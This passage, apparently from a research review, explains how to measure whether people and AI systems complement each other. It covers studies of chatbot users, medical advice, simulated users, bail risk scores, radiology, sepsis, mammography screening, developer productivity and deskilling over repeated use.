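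A further analysis of the free-text scores gives better evidence of a joint contribution. In cases where the person and the AI were each more likely than not to be wrong alone, teams were 4.6 points more accurate (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than if they had followed whichever of the two was more accurate on the question. Conversation therefore seems to have produced some right answers that neither would probably have reached alone. However, these cases were selected for being hard, and the gain was too small to raise the score of people with GPT-4o above GPT-4o's own overall free-text score.

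To investigate what good collaborators do, Riedl and Weidmann also had a language model rate users' messages for theory of mind, meaning here that the user considered what the AI knew or needed to know. Users with higher ratings did better with the AI. The link between their ratings and their accuracy without the AI was weaker and could be due to chance. Users also got better replies on questions where their messages were rated higher than usual for them. But a clear, complete message may get both a high rating and a good reply even if its writer didn't consider what the AI knew or needed to know. Researchers could run a trial that teaches some users to write such messages, to test whether the habit itself helps.

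Everyone worked alone before using the chatbot, so the data don't measure how people perform alone afterwards. The models date from 2024. Current ones would probably get nearly all of these questions right in free text, so users might gain more from the AI but improve less on its answers.

### Where the right answer got lost

The transcripts show why people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. Users entered the question almost exactly as written, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. Using a benchmark score to predict how well people will do with a model assumes that they use it this way.

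They then looked at questions that the AI had answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs but users got wrong. In over 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time and no clear answer 43% of the time. So in most cases the user had no right answer to accept. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information that the problem needed.

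Conversation could also help. Some users correctly answered questions that the model got right in fewer than 10% of free-text runs. In almost half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, and in about 10% of them it moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one as the conversation went on. Among people who answered before using the chatbot, its help corrected 54% of wrong answers and led people to change 10% of right answers to wrong ones.

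### Members of the public with medical questions

ChatBench's participants started with a complete question, but someone who feels ill has to work out which facts matter before asking anything. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this situation with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Each scenario included unneeded details about the patient's life and medical history, as a real case would.

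The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
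|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Users of each model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse at choosing the level of care and clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds. The chatbots therefore failed even the test of augmentation, although the models alone did well at naming conditions.

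The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they depended on a user's account. In about half of that 69%, users then left the condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

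Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

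The gap between 95% and 34.5% may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, which favored long lists, and users' lists were short. The question about level of care doesn't have this problem because each answer is a single choice. On that question, people with GPT-4o still scored at least 20 points below GPT-4o alone.

The two studies got different results partly because their human-alone groups differed. Chang's participants had no other tools when they worked alone, whereas Bean's control group could search the web. Chang's users also had the question and four possible answers in front of them. Bean's medical study is closer to how people look for health advice, though its participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. It tested models from 2024, so a newer chatbot needs its own trial.

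Researchers can record three scores for any assistant of this kind: how often the AI is right when given all the relevant information, how often it gives the user a right answer, and how often the user's final answer is right. The drop from the first score to the second comes from how the user and the AI exchange information, so better questions from the AI could reduce it. The change from the second to the third comes from what the user does with the AI's answers, and fewer or clearer suggestions might reduce any loss there.

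### Whether simulated users can replace real ones

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the scenarios and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. How often they did so in each scenario was also essentially unrelated to how often real people did, so the simulation didn't reveal which scenarios real people would find hard.

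Training a simulator on real conversations can improve it. Chang and colleagues trained one on their participants' conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. Before training, the correlation across questions between simulated and real users' accuracy was 0.41 with GPT-4o as the chatbot and 0.39 with Llama. Training raised these figures to 0.63 and 0.65. But for Llama, the free-text AI-alone score already had a correlation of 0.61 with real users' accuracy, so the simulator added little. The test also used the same two chatbots as the training, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a new one.

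Simulated users can make an AI look better than it is by being too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of an airline or an online shop. Both groups worked through the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulators tended to stay polite when things went wrong and to give all the details at once. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

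The most important requirement for simulated users in tests of complementarity is that they object to the AI's mistakes as often as real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compared the user's next message with one from a GPT-based simulator. The table shows how often the real and simulated users disputed the chatbot's position, split by whether that position was judged correct.

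| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19% | 24% |
| Simulator, after a challenge | 21% | 49% |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7% | 12% |
| Simulator, after an endorsement | 16% | 58% |

Real users objected only slightly more often when the chatbot was wrong, while the simulator objected far more often. A trial with this simulator would therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors users correct. The figures for real users cover only those who replied, and some who spotted an error may have left instead. Simulators also differ, and three others that Huang tested were close to real users in how much more they objected to a challenge than to an endorsement.

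Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not fix these problems. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking that the conclusions hold by having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Testing with people is essential for a claim that users and an AI complement each other, because the claim is about what real users contribute.

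### Training an assistant to collaborate

A doctor whose patient leaves out a symptom can ask about it. Chatbots may not learn to do this if their training rewards each reply separately, since a question doesn't solve the user's problem by itself. Developers can instead reward the whole conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe one way to do so:

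1. A simulated user receives a goal that the assistant can't see, such as making a text more concise.
2. The two exchange messages for up to five rounds.
3. Two other language models, which know the goal, score how well the assistant served it over the whole conversation.
4. The training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Under this scheme, a question that uses up a turn can still pay off if the answer leads to a better result.

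*CollabLLM* (2025) tested an earlier system of this kind with 201 people. Of those who used the system, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the model it was built on. They also spent 10.4% less time on the task than people using the original model. People took longest with a version of the original model set up to be more proactive, so asking more questions doesn't by itself save time. The trial had no unaided group, so it doesn't test augmentation.

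Suh and colleagues asked whether the choice of simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained one assistant with a language model playing the user, and another with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing for at least five rounds. In every round they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred.

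People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. During development, the first assistant's score in conversations with the role-playing model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. It scored only 72.9 with the more realistic simulator, because most of what it had learned worked only on the role-playing model.

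These results show that training can produce assistants people prefer, but people may prefer an assistant without making better decisions with it. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the better assistant improved most on open-ended work such as creative writing, and showed no clear change in numerical accuracy or the correctness of its code. To test for complementarity, researchers could repeat the medical trial with two versions of one model, only one of them trained to ask for missing symptoms. They could then check whether users gave the trained version more of the relevant facts and reached better final answers.

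### What to measure when an agent does the whole task

When people delegate a task to an agent, they contribute mainly by writing the instructions, stepping in during the work and checking the result. A single score for the finished work doesn't separate these contributions, so researchers need to measure each one.

Researchers can test users' instructions by running the agent on them several times without further human help, then comparing the results with those from a complete reference brief. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the reference brief and 60% with users' instructions, the difference is 20 percentage points. Another set of runs in which the agent can ask questions would show how much of that gap it can close. Researchers should give participants the goal in a form they can't paste into their instructions, such as a sketch of the chart they want. Otherwise the test measures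 how well the researchers wrote the task.

A similar comparison can test whether a user's interventions help. If the agent works in a test environment, researchers can save its state whenever the user steps in, and later rerun the agent from that point without the intervention. If it does just as well, the intervention didn't help.

For the final check, researchers need to know how many bad results users catch and how many good ones they spoil. Suppose the agent's work is correct with probability $q$. Write $d$ for the share of bad results that the user both notices and repairs, and $s$ for the share of good results that the user makes worse. The final accuracy is then

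$$q(1-s) + (1-q)\,d.$$

As with advice, the user improves on the AI alone only by correcting more results than they spoil.

If the agent is right 80% of the time and the user repairs 40% of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct work, accuracy rises to 84%. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, the same user would lower accuracy to about 94%. Researchers who plant errors to measure $d$ should therefore also include plenty of correct work, or they will miss the harm users do by spoiling it.

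An agent's work is often partly right, which makes a user's reliance on it harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about the output of language models in general. For example, a user who accepts a report with a sound analysis and one false figure has relied on the AI appropriately for the analysis but not for the figure. Researchers can divide the work into parts that they can check separately, such as claims in a report or functions in a program, and record what the user did with each.

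Tests of these assistants also need a sound way to decide whether the whole task succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, an automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Users judged the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The agent may sometimes have found a valid solution that the check didn't allow for, or the user may have missed a mistake. Experts could review a sample of the disagreements to find out which was more common. If users were usually wrong in these cases, their approval would be a poor safeguard.

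The last measure is time. Delegation saves the user time if

$$t_{\text{instruct}} + t_{\text{supervise}} + t_{\text{check}} + p\,t_{\text{redo}} < t_{\text{alone}},$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks that the user has to redo. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. Writing the instructions takes 10 minutes, supervising takes 15 and checking takes 20, and the user has to redo 30% of tasks from scratch. The average is 45 + 36 = 81 minutes, a saving of 39. Time spent waiting for the agent belongs in a separate record, because the user may be able to do other work meanwhile.

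A user who skips the check saves another 20 minutes, plus the time needed to redo any failures the check would have found. If researchers measured only time, this careless user would look like the best one. They should therefore report time together with the accuracy of the finished work, and count the hours someone later spends fixing errors the user missed.

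## Trials with professionals on their own work

Most of the experiments so far used tasks picked by researchers and ended when the participant gave an answer. In real work, a better decision may not change the outcome, the right answer may never be known, and people can refuse to work without the AI. Three trials below, on bail, breast screening and software, took place during real work, while the studies of debt cases, X-rays and sepsis used past or written cases.

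### A risk score in a bail court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the effect of showing the judge a risk score. The score uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a further formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw the ratings and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk gave out the numbers in order, so the assignment was effectively random.

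The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature bond without the score, and 705 of 948 with it.

The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, the share released on a signature bond was 45% with the score and 58% without it. But the score didn't clearly change the rate of new crimes, which occurred in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it, or missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

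Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and the judge's bail decision seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of people. A study that measured only judges' decisions would have found that the tool influenced them, but missed that this influence made no difference. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects even on decisions.

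### Scoring decisions when some outcomes are missing

To find out whether the score made the judge more accurate, researchers need to know which decisions were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counts a decision as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble on it, or requires bail from someone who would not. But when the judge requires bail, nobody sees what the person would have done without it. Even those who pay and go free have money at stake, which could change how they behave.

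The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show the problem:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, new crime (error) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail (could be either) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The unaided judge's error rate could be as low as 22.4%, if all 238 people given bail would have committed a crime, or as high as 47.6%, if none would have. Yet researchers can still estimate how much the score changed the error rate:

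1. Because assignment was random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.
2. In each group, that share is made up of people the judge correctly released and people the judge needlessly required to post bail.
3. With the score, the share of correct releases was 0.67 points higher. The share of needless bail must therefore have been 0.67 points lower, although nobody can tell which bail decisions were the needless ones.
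4. The share of mistaken releases was 1.07 points lower, which the records show directly.

Write $m$ for the share of mistaken releases and $c$ for the share of correct ones. The change in the error rate is then

$$(m_{\text{team}} - m_{\text{human}}) - (c_{\text{team}} - c_{\text{human}}) = -1.07 - 0.67 = -1.74 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for this simple estimate runs from a 9-point fall to a 5.5-point rise, so the trial provides little evidence that the score helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the details of each case, found no clear improvement.

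The method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. It also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides others. To make this more plausible, the researchers used only each person's first case.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but researchers know what it recommended in every case. When the judge released someone, the outcome shows whether the algorithm's recommendation was right. When the judge and the algorithm both chose bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference between them. That leaves 89 unresolved cases, out of the 943 decisions made without the score, in which the judge required bail but the algorithm would have released the person.

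Each of the 89 could count for either side, so the comparison gives a range of possible differences. The range is about 19 points wide when researchers use only the unaided group. Random assignment lets them narrow it by using both groups.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the unaided judge is clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, 0.35 times as bad is enough. Meta's language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the risk score, was also harsher than the judge.

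With only two groups, the trial gave evidence on all three comparisons. The judge did no better with the score than without it, so the trial didn't find complementarity. The definition of a correct decision also has a weakness, because it counts requiring bail from someone who would commit a crime either way as correct, although this prevents nothing. If bail affects only 5% of people, even a much more accurate judge could have prevented few crimes.

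### Reviewing default judgments

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company suing them can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff must then check that the paperwork supports the claim. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and quotes the passages behind each recommendation. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 past cases each, with or without the assistant.

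Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students using the assistant 93.7%. Students also worked 26% faster with the assistant. Students using the assistant did better than both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the assistant alone was small enough to be due to chance.

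Average accuracy is a poor guide here because most paperwork is in order. Each group made 1,428 checks, and only 89 of them involved a real defect, so a reviewer who approved everything would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the team. The study's figures for each requirement imply the following counts:

| | Students alone | Students with assistant | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 | 0 |
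| Needless objections | about 144 | about 76 | 0 |

The assistant reduced both kinds of error, and about nine tenths of the improvement came from fewer needless objections. To decide whether to keep a reviewer, a court would need the same counts for the assistant alone. It would also have to decide how many needless objections it would accept to find one more defect.

The study made all three comparisons, but with students rather than the court staff who do the job. The students were new to these cases and had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, although six had defects serious enough to justify rejection. Staff might therefore gain more from the assistant than the students did, or they might have too little time to check its output.

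### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past chest X-rays on a screen much like the one they use at work. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Five chest specialists provided the answers that counted as correct.

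The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI and the radiologists therefore both had something to contribute, and an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

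To explain the missing gain, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists changed their minds. Write $O$ for the odds that a radiologist gives to a condition before seeing the AI's prediction, so that someone who is 80% sure has odds of 4. Write $L$ for the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. The new odds are

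$$O_{\text{new}} = O^{d} \times L^{b}.$$

An ideal reader would set $d$ and $b$ to 1 and include in $L$ only what the AI's prediction adds to what the reader already knows. The model that best fitted the radiologists had $d = 0.87$ and $b = 0.26$, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

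Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. If that evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, they should become 94% sure. If it comes only from a shadow the radiologist has already seen, they should stay at 80%. The fitted formula gives about 83% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

Radiologists who treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen themselves can even revise their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of it. On its own, this prediction should raise the radiologist's estimate above 10%. But if the radiologist has seen a shadow, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a 60% chance, a prediction of 30% should lower the estimate.

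Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what would happen if a reader treated the AI's evidence as independent. They then measured how the AI had actually changed the radiologists' errors, defined as the distance between the stated probability and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
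|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, but too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The AI made the radiologists worse in some cases because they double-counted the evidence they shared with it. If their only mistake had been giving the AI too little weight, they would have gained less than they could have, but it wouldn't have made them worse.

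This study also made all three comparisons. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend sending most cases either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, unless training can correct the mistakes radiologists make when using the AI's predictions.

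The study doesn't show what happened to patients. Its AI also dates from 2019, and radiologists might add less to a newer one. The average hides differences between people, too. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes research in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

### Sepsis advice that doctors adapted

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They estimated that following its recommendations would have led to better results overall than the treatments doctors had chosen, but not in some kinds of complex case.

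They then gave complex written cases to 228 critical care physicians in the US. Each physician received one form of AI advice on all but one of the cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
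| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did better than unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish complementarity. Physicians given one recommendation did clearly better than those told what to avoid, although the researchers had chosen the less direct forms of advice to keep physicians from following bad recommendations.

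When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. When the recommendation was good, these neighbouring choices fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. The two changes clearly differed, although the rise with poor advice could by itself be due to chance. With poor advice, neighbouring choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

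Measures that count only whether users accept or reject advice would miss this influence, because a physician who starts from a poor recommendation and improves it does neither. But physicians also copied the AI. With advice, they chose exactly what it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

It is less certain why advice that was usually wrong didn't do more harm. The researchers suggest that it made physicians reconsider the case, but only seven of the 158 who wrote comments said so. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the results don't show how the AI would affect ordinary sepsis care.

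### A screening trial with patient outcomes

The Swedish MASAI trial followed about 106,000 women who had mammograms in 2021 and 2022. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial tested routing and advice together.

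*The Lancet* published the main results in January 2026. The key outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those found between a clear mammogram and the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

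Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the control group (73.8%), with no increase in the share of healthy women wrongly flagged. Random assignment had made the groups similar, so the 65 extra known cancers in the AI group may include some that screening found earlier and others that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises the detection rate without helping anyone, so the number of interval cancers is the better guide, though neither measure shows whether fewer women died.

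MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group had the AI decide alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance.

### Developers who were slower but felt faster

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are long out of date. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%.

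Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut it by 20%. The measured slowdown was 19%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had cut the time for that task by 20% would have to believe it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Those who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

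Developers also kept some tasks out of the follow-up because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of 100 equally long tasks and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%, but if developers leave out those 30 tasks, the measured saving will be only 5%. Comparing the two trials therefore can't measure how much the tools improved, because the mix of people and tasks changed as well.

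Both trials compared developers' speed with and without AI, but neither tested an AI alone on the same tasks. That missing test matters more now that agents can often finish a day's software work, because a speedup doesn't show whether the developer is adding little to the agent's work or catching its most serious mistakes.

### Why users' own estimates are not enough

The developers had done the work themselves and still misjudged whether AI had sped them up. A developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never see how long the same task would have taken the other way. They may also judge speed by effort, and waiting for an AI can feel easier than writing code even if it takes longer.

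The radiologists also liked a tool that brought no average gain. Only 13% of those surveyed thought the AI was unlikely to help in clinical practice. They could remember cases where it had helped, but without the correct answers they could not count the cases where it had misled them. Chanda's dermatology physicians would have had the same problem with any wrong answer that the citations seemed to support.

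Users can also miss a real benefit. The law students became clearly more accurate with the assistant, but their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Since users can either overestimate or underestimate the benefit, researchers can't correct their estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

Users' beliefs are still worth recording because they affect who joins a trial and which tasks they bring to it. Asking developers to estimate the time for every task, including those they hold back, would show how the withheld tasks differ from the tasks they submit. Only random assignment can measure AI's effect on the submitted tasks.

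## Measuring what happens to users' skills and control over time

People who try an AI tool for the first time bring skills they learned without it. Six months later, they may have learned from the tool, stopped checking its answers, started ignoring it or lost practice at doing the work themselves. A one-session trial ends before any of this can happen, so it can't show whether the tool will support users' judgment or gradually replace it. A longer trial can show this only if it has a comparison group, because people also improve with experience and the cases they see may change.

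### Four effects of repeated use

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes into four effects. Each effect compares the average scores of people with different histories at the same point in time. The average score is written $Y(\text{past}, \text{now})$, where each value is 1 if people had the AI at that stage and 0 if they didn't. For example, $Y(1,0)$ is the average score of people who had the AI for every earlier decision but not for this one.

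| Effect | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$ | How people who have always had the AI compare with people who never have |
| Immediate | $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$ | What happens when people get the AI for the first time |
| Habituation | $Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$ | How regular users compare with first-time users |
| Skilling | $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$ | How regular users who have just lost the AI compare with people who never had it |

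The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose that after six months, people who have never had the AI get 70% of cases right, and people using it for the first time get 80%. Regular users get 76% with the AI and 66% on the day they lose it. The immediate effect, the only one a one-session trial would measure, is +10 points (80 − 70). The habituation effect is −4 (76 − 80), so the global effect is +6. The skilling effect is also −4 (66 − 70).

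If a hospital switched the tool off for a day to check its value, it would count lost skill as a benefit of the tool. Its regular users would drop from 76% to 66%, the same ten-point difference the tool made at the start, but four of those points come from skill the users have lost. The switch-off test measures the global effect minus the skilling effect.

When the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, users may be deferring to the AI too much, or they may have grown tired of it and begun to ignore good advice. These problems need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which is happening. Tracking RAIR and RSR would also help, since growing deference should lower RSR and growing neglect should lower RAIR. If the tool harms decisions at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise with it before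 they use it on real cases.

A tool's benefit can also shrink without any habituation. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the help from quotations had almost disappeared by the time the raters were more practised. If the raters had simply become better on their own, the immediate effect would have fallen with no change in how people used the AI, and an equally practised rater using it for the first time would have gained just as little.

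### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, researchers need some people who start using the AI late and others who lose it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. In a trial with five periods, researchers would randomly assign people to one of ten groups:

- one group has the AI throughout, and one never has it
- four groups start without it and get it in period 2, 3, 4 or 5
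- four groups start with it and lose it in period 2, 3, 4 or 5.

In period 4, for instance, comparing people who have just received the AI with people who have not had it yet gives the immediate effect. Comparing the new recipients with people who have had it all along gives the habituation effect. Comparing people who have just lost it with people who have never had it gives the skilling effect. All of these scores come from the same period, so a general change in the cases affects every group. People who lose the AI stay without it, so their later scores can also show whether a lost skill returns.

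The design spreads people over many groups, which leaves fewer for estimating the global effect. If only that effect matters, a trial with two groups is more efficient. The design also requires that the AI stay the same throughout and that users not influence one another.

### Why randomising single decisions gives biased answers

Many trials randomize whether the user sees the AI case by case, as the bail trial in Wisconsin did and as METR did with programming tasks. People in such a trial have the AI about half the time, so they never get as used to it as someone who always has it. Using it may also change the decisions they make without it, which makes those decisions a poor stand-in for those of people who have never used it. Imai and colleagues looked for such carry-over between the bail judge's cases and found none, but they acknowledge their test may have been too weak to detect it.

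Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three simple models of behaviour. In one, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. Suppose that constant use eventually raises agreement by 20 points on yes-or-no cases, and that the AI is right 80% of the time. Of the answers that change to match the AI, 80% become right and 20% become wrong, so accuracy rises by

$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times 20 = 12 \text{ points}.$$

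People who have the AI in only half their cases form a habit half as strong, so the trial measures only six of these twelve points. In another model, people become less willing to follow the AI each time it makes a mistake. The same trial then overstates how well the tool would work in constant use.

The first model probably makes deferring to the AI look better than it is, because it assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not the user agrees with it. Among the dermatology physicians described earlier, the AI was right less often when they disagreed with it.

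Staggering starts and stops removes the bias that comes from randomising single decisions, but makes the estimates noisier. In simulations of the first model, the staggered design had a smaller total error for the global effect than randomising single decisions only with about 175 people or more. That number rose to about 833 if constant use raised agreement by 10 points instead of 20. But randomising single decisions can't give the other three effects without further assumptions about how people adapt.

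Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after people lost access to it. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. An AI tool searched for papers, screened them, and extracted the data, which one researcher then corrected, so another reviewer might arrive at a slightly different count.

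### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI for spotting polyps, then used it on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

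In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway across 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Share of patients with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
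|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

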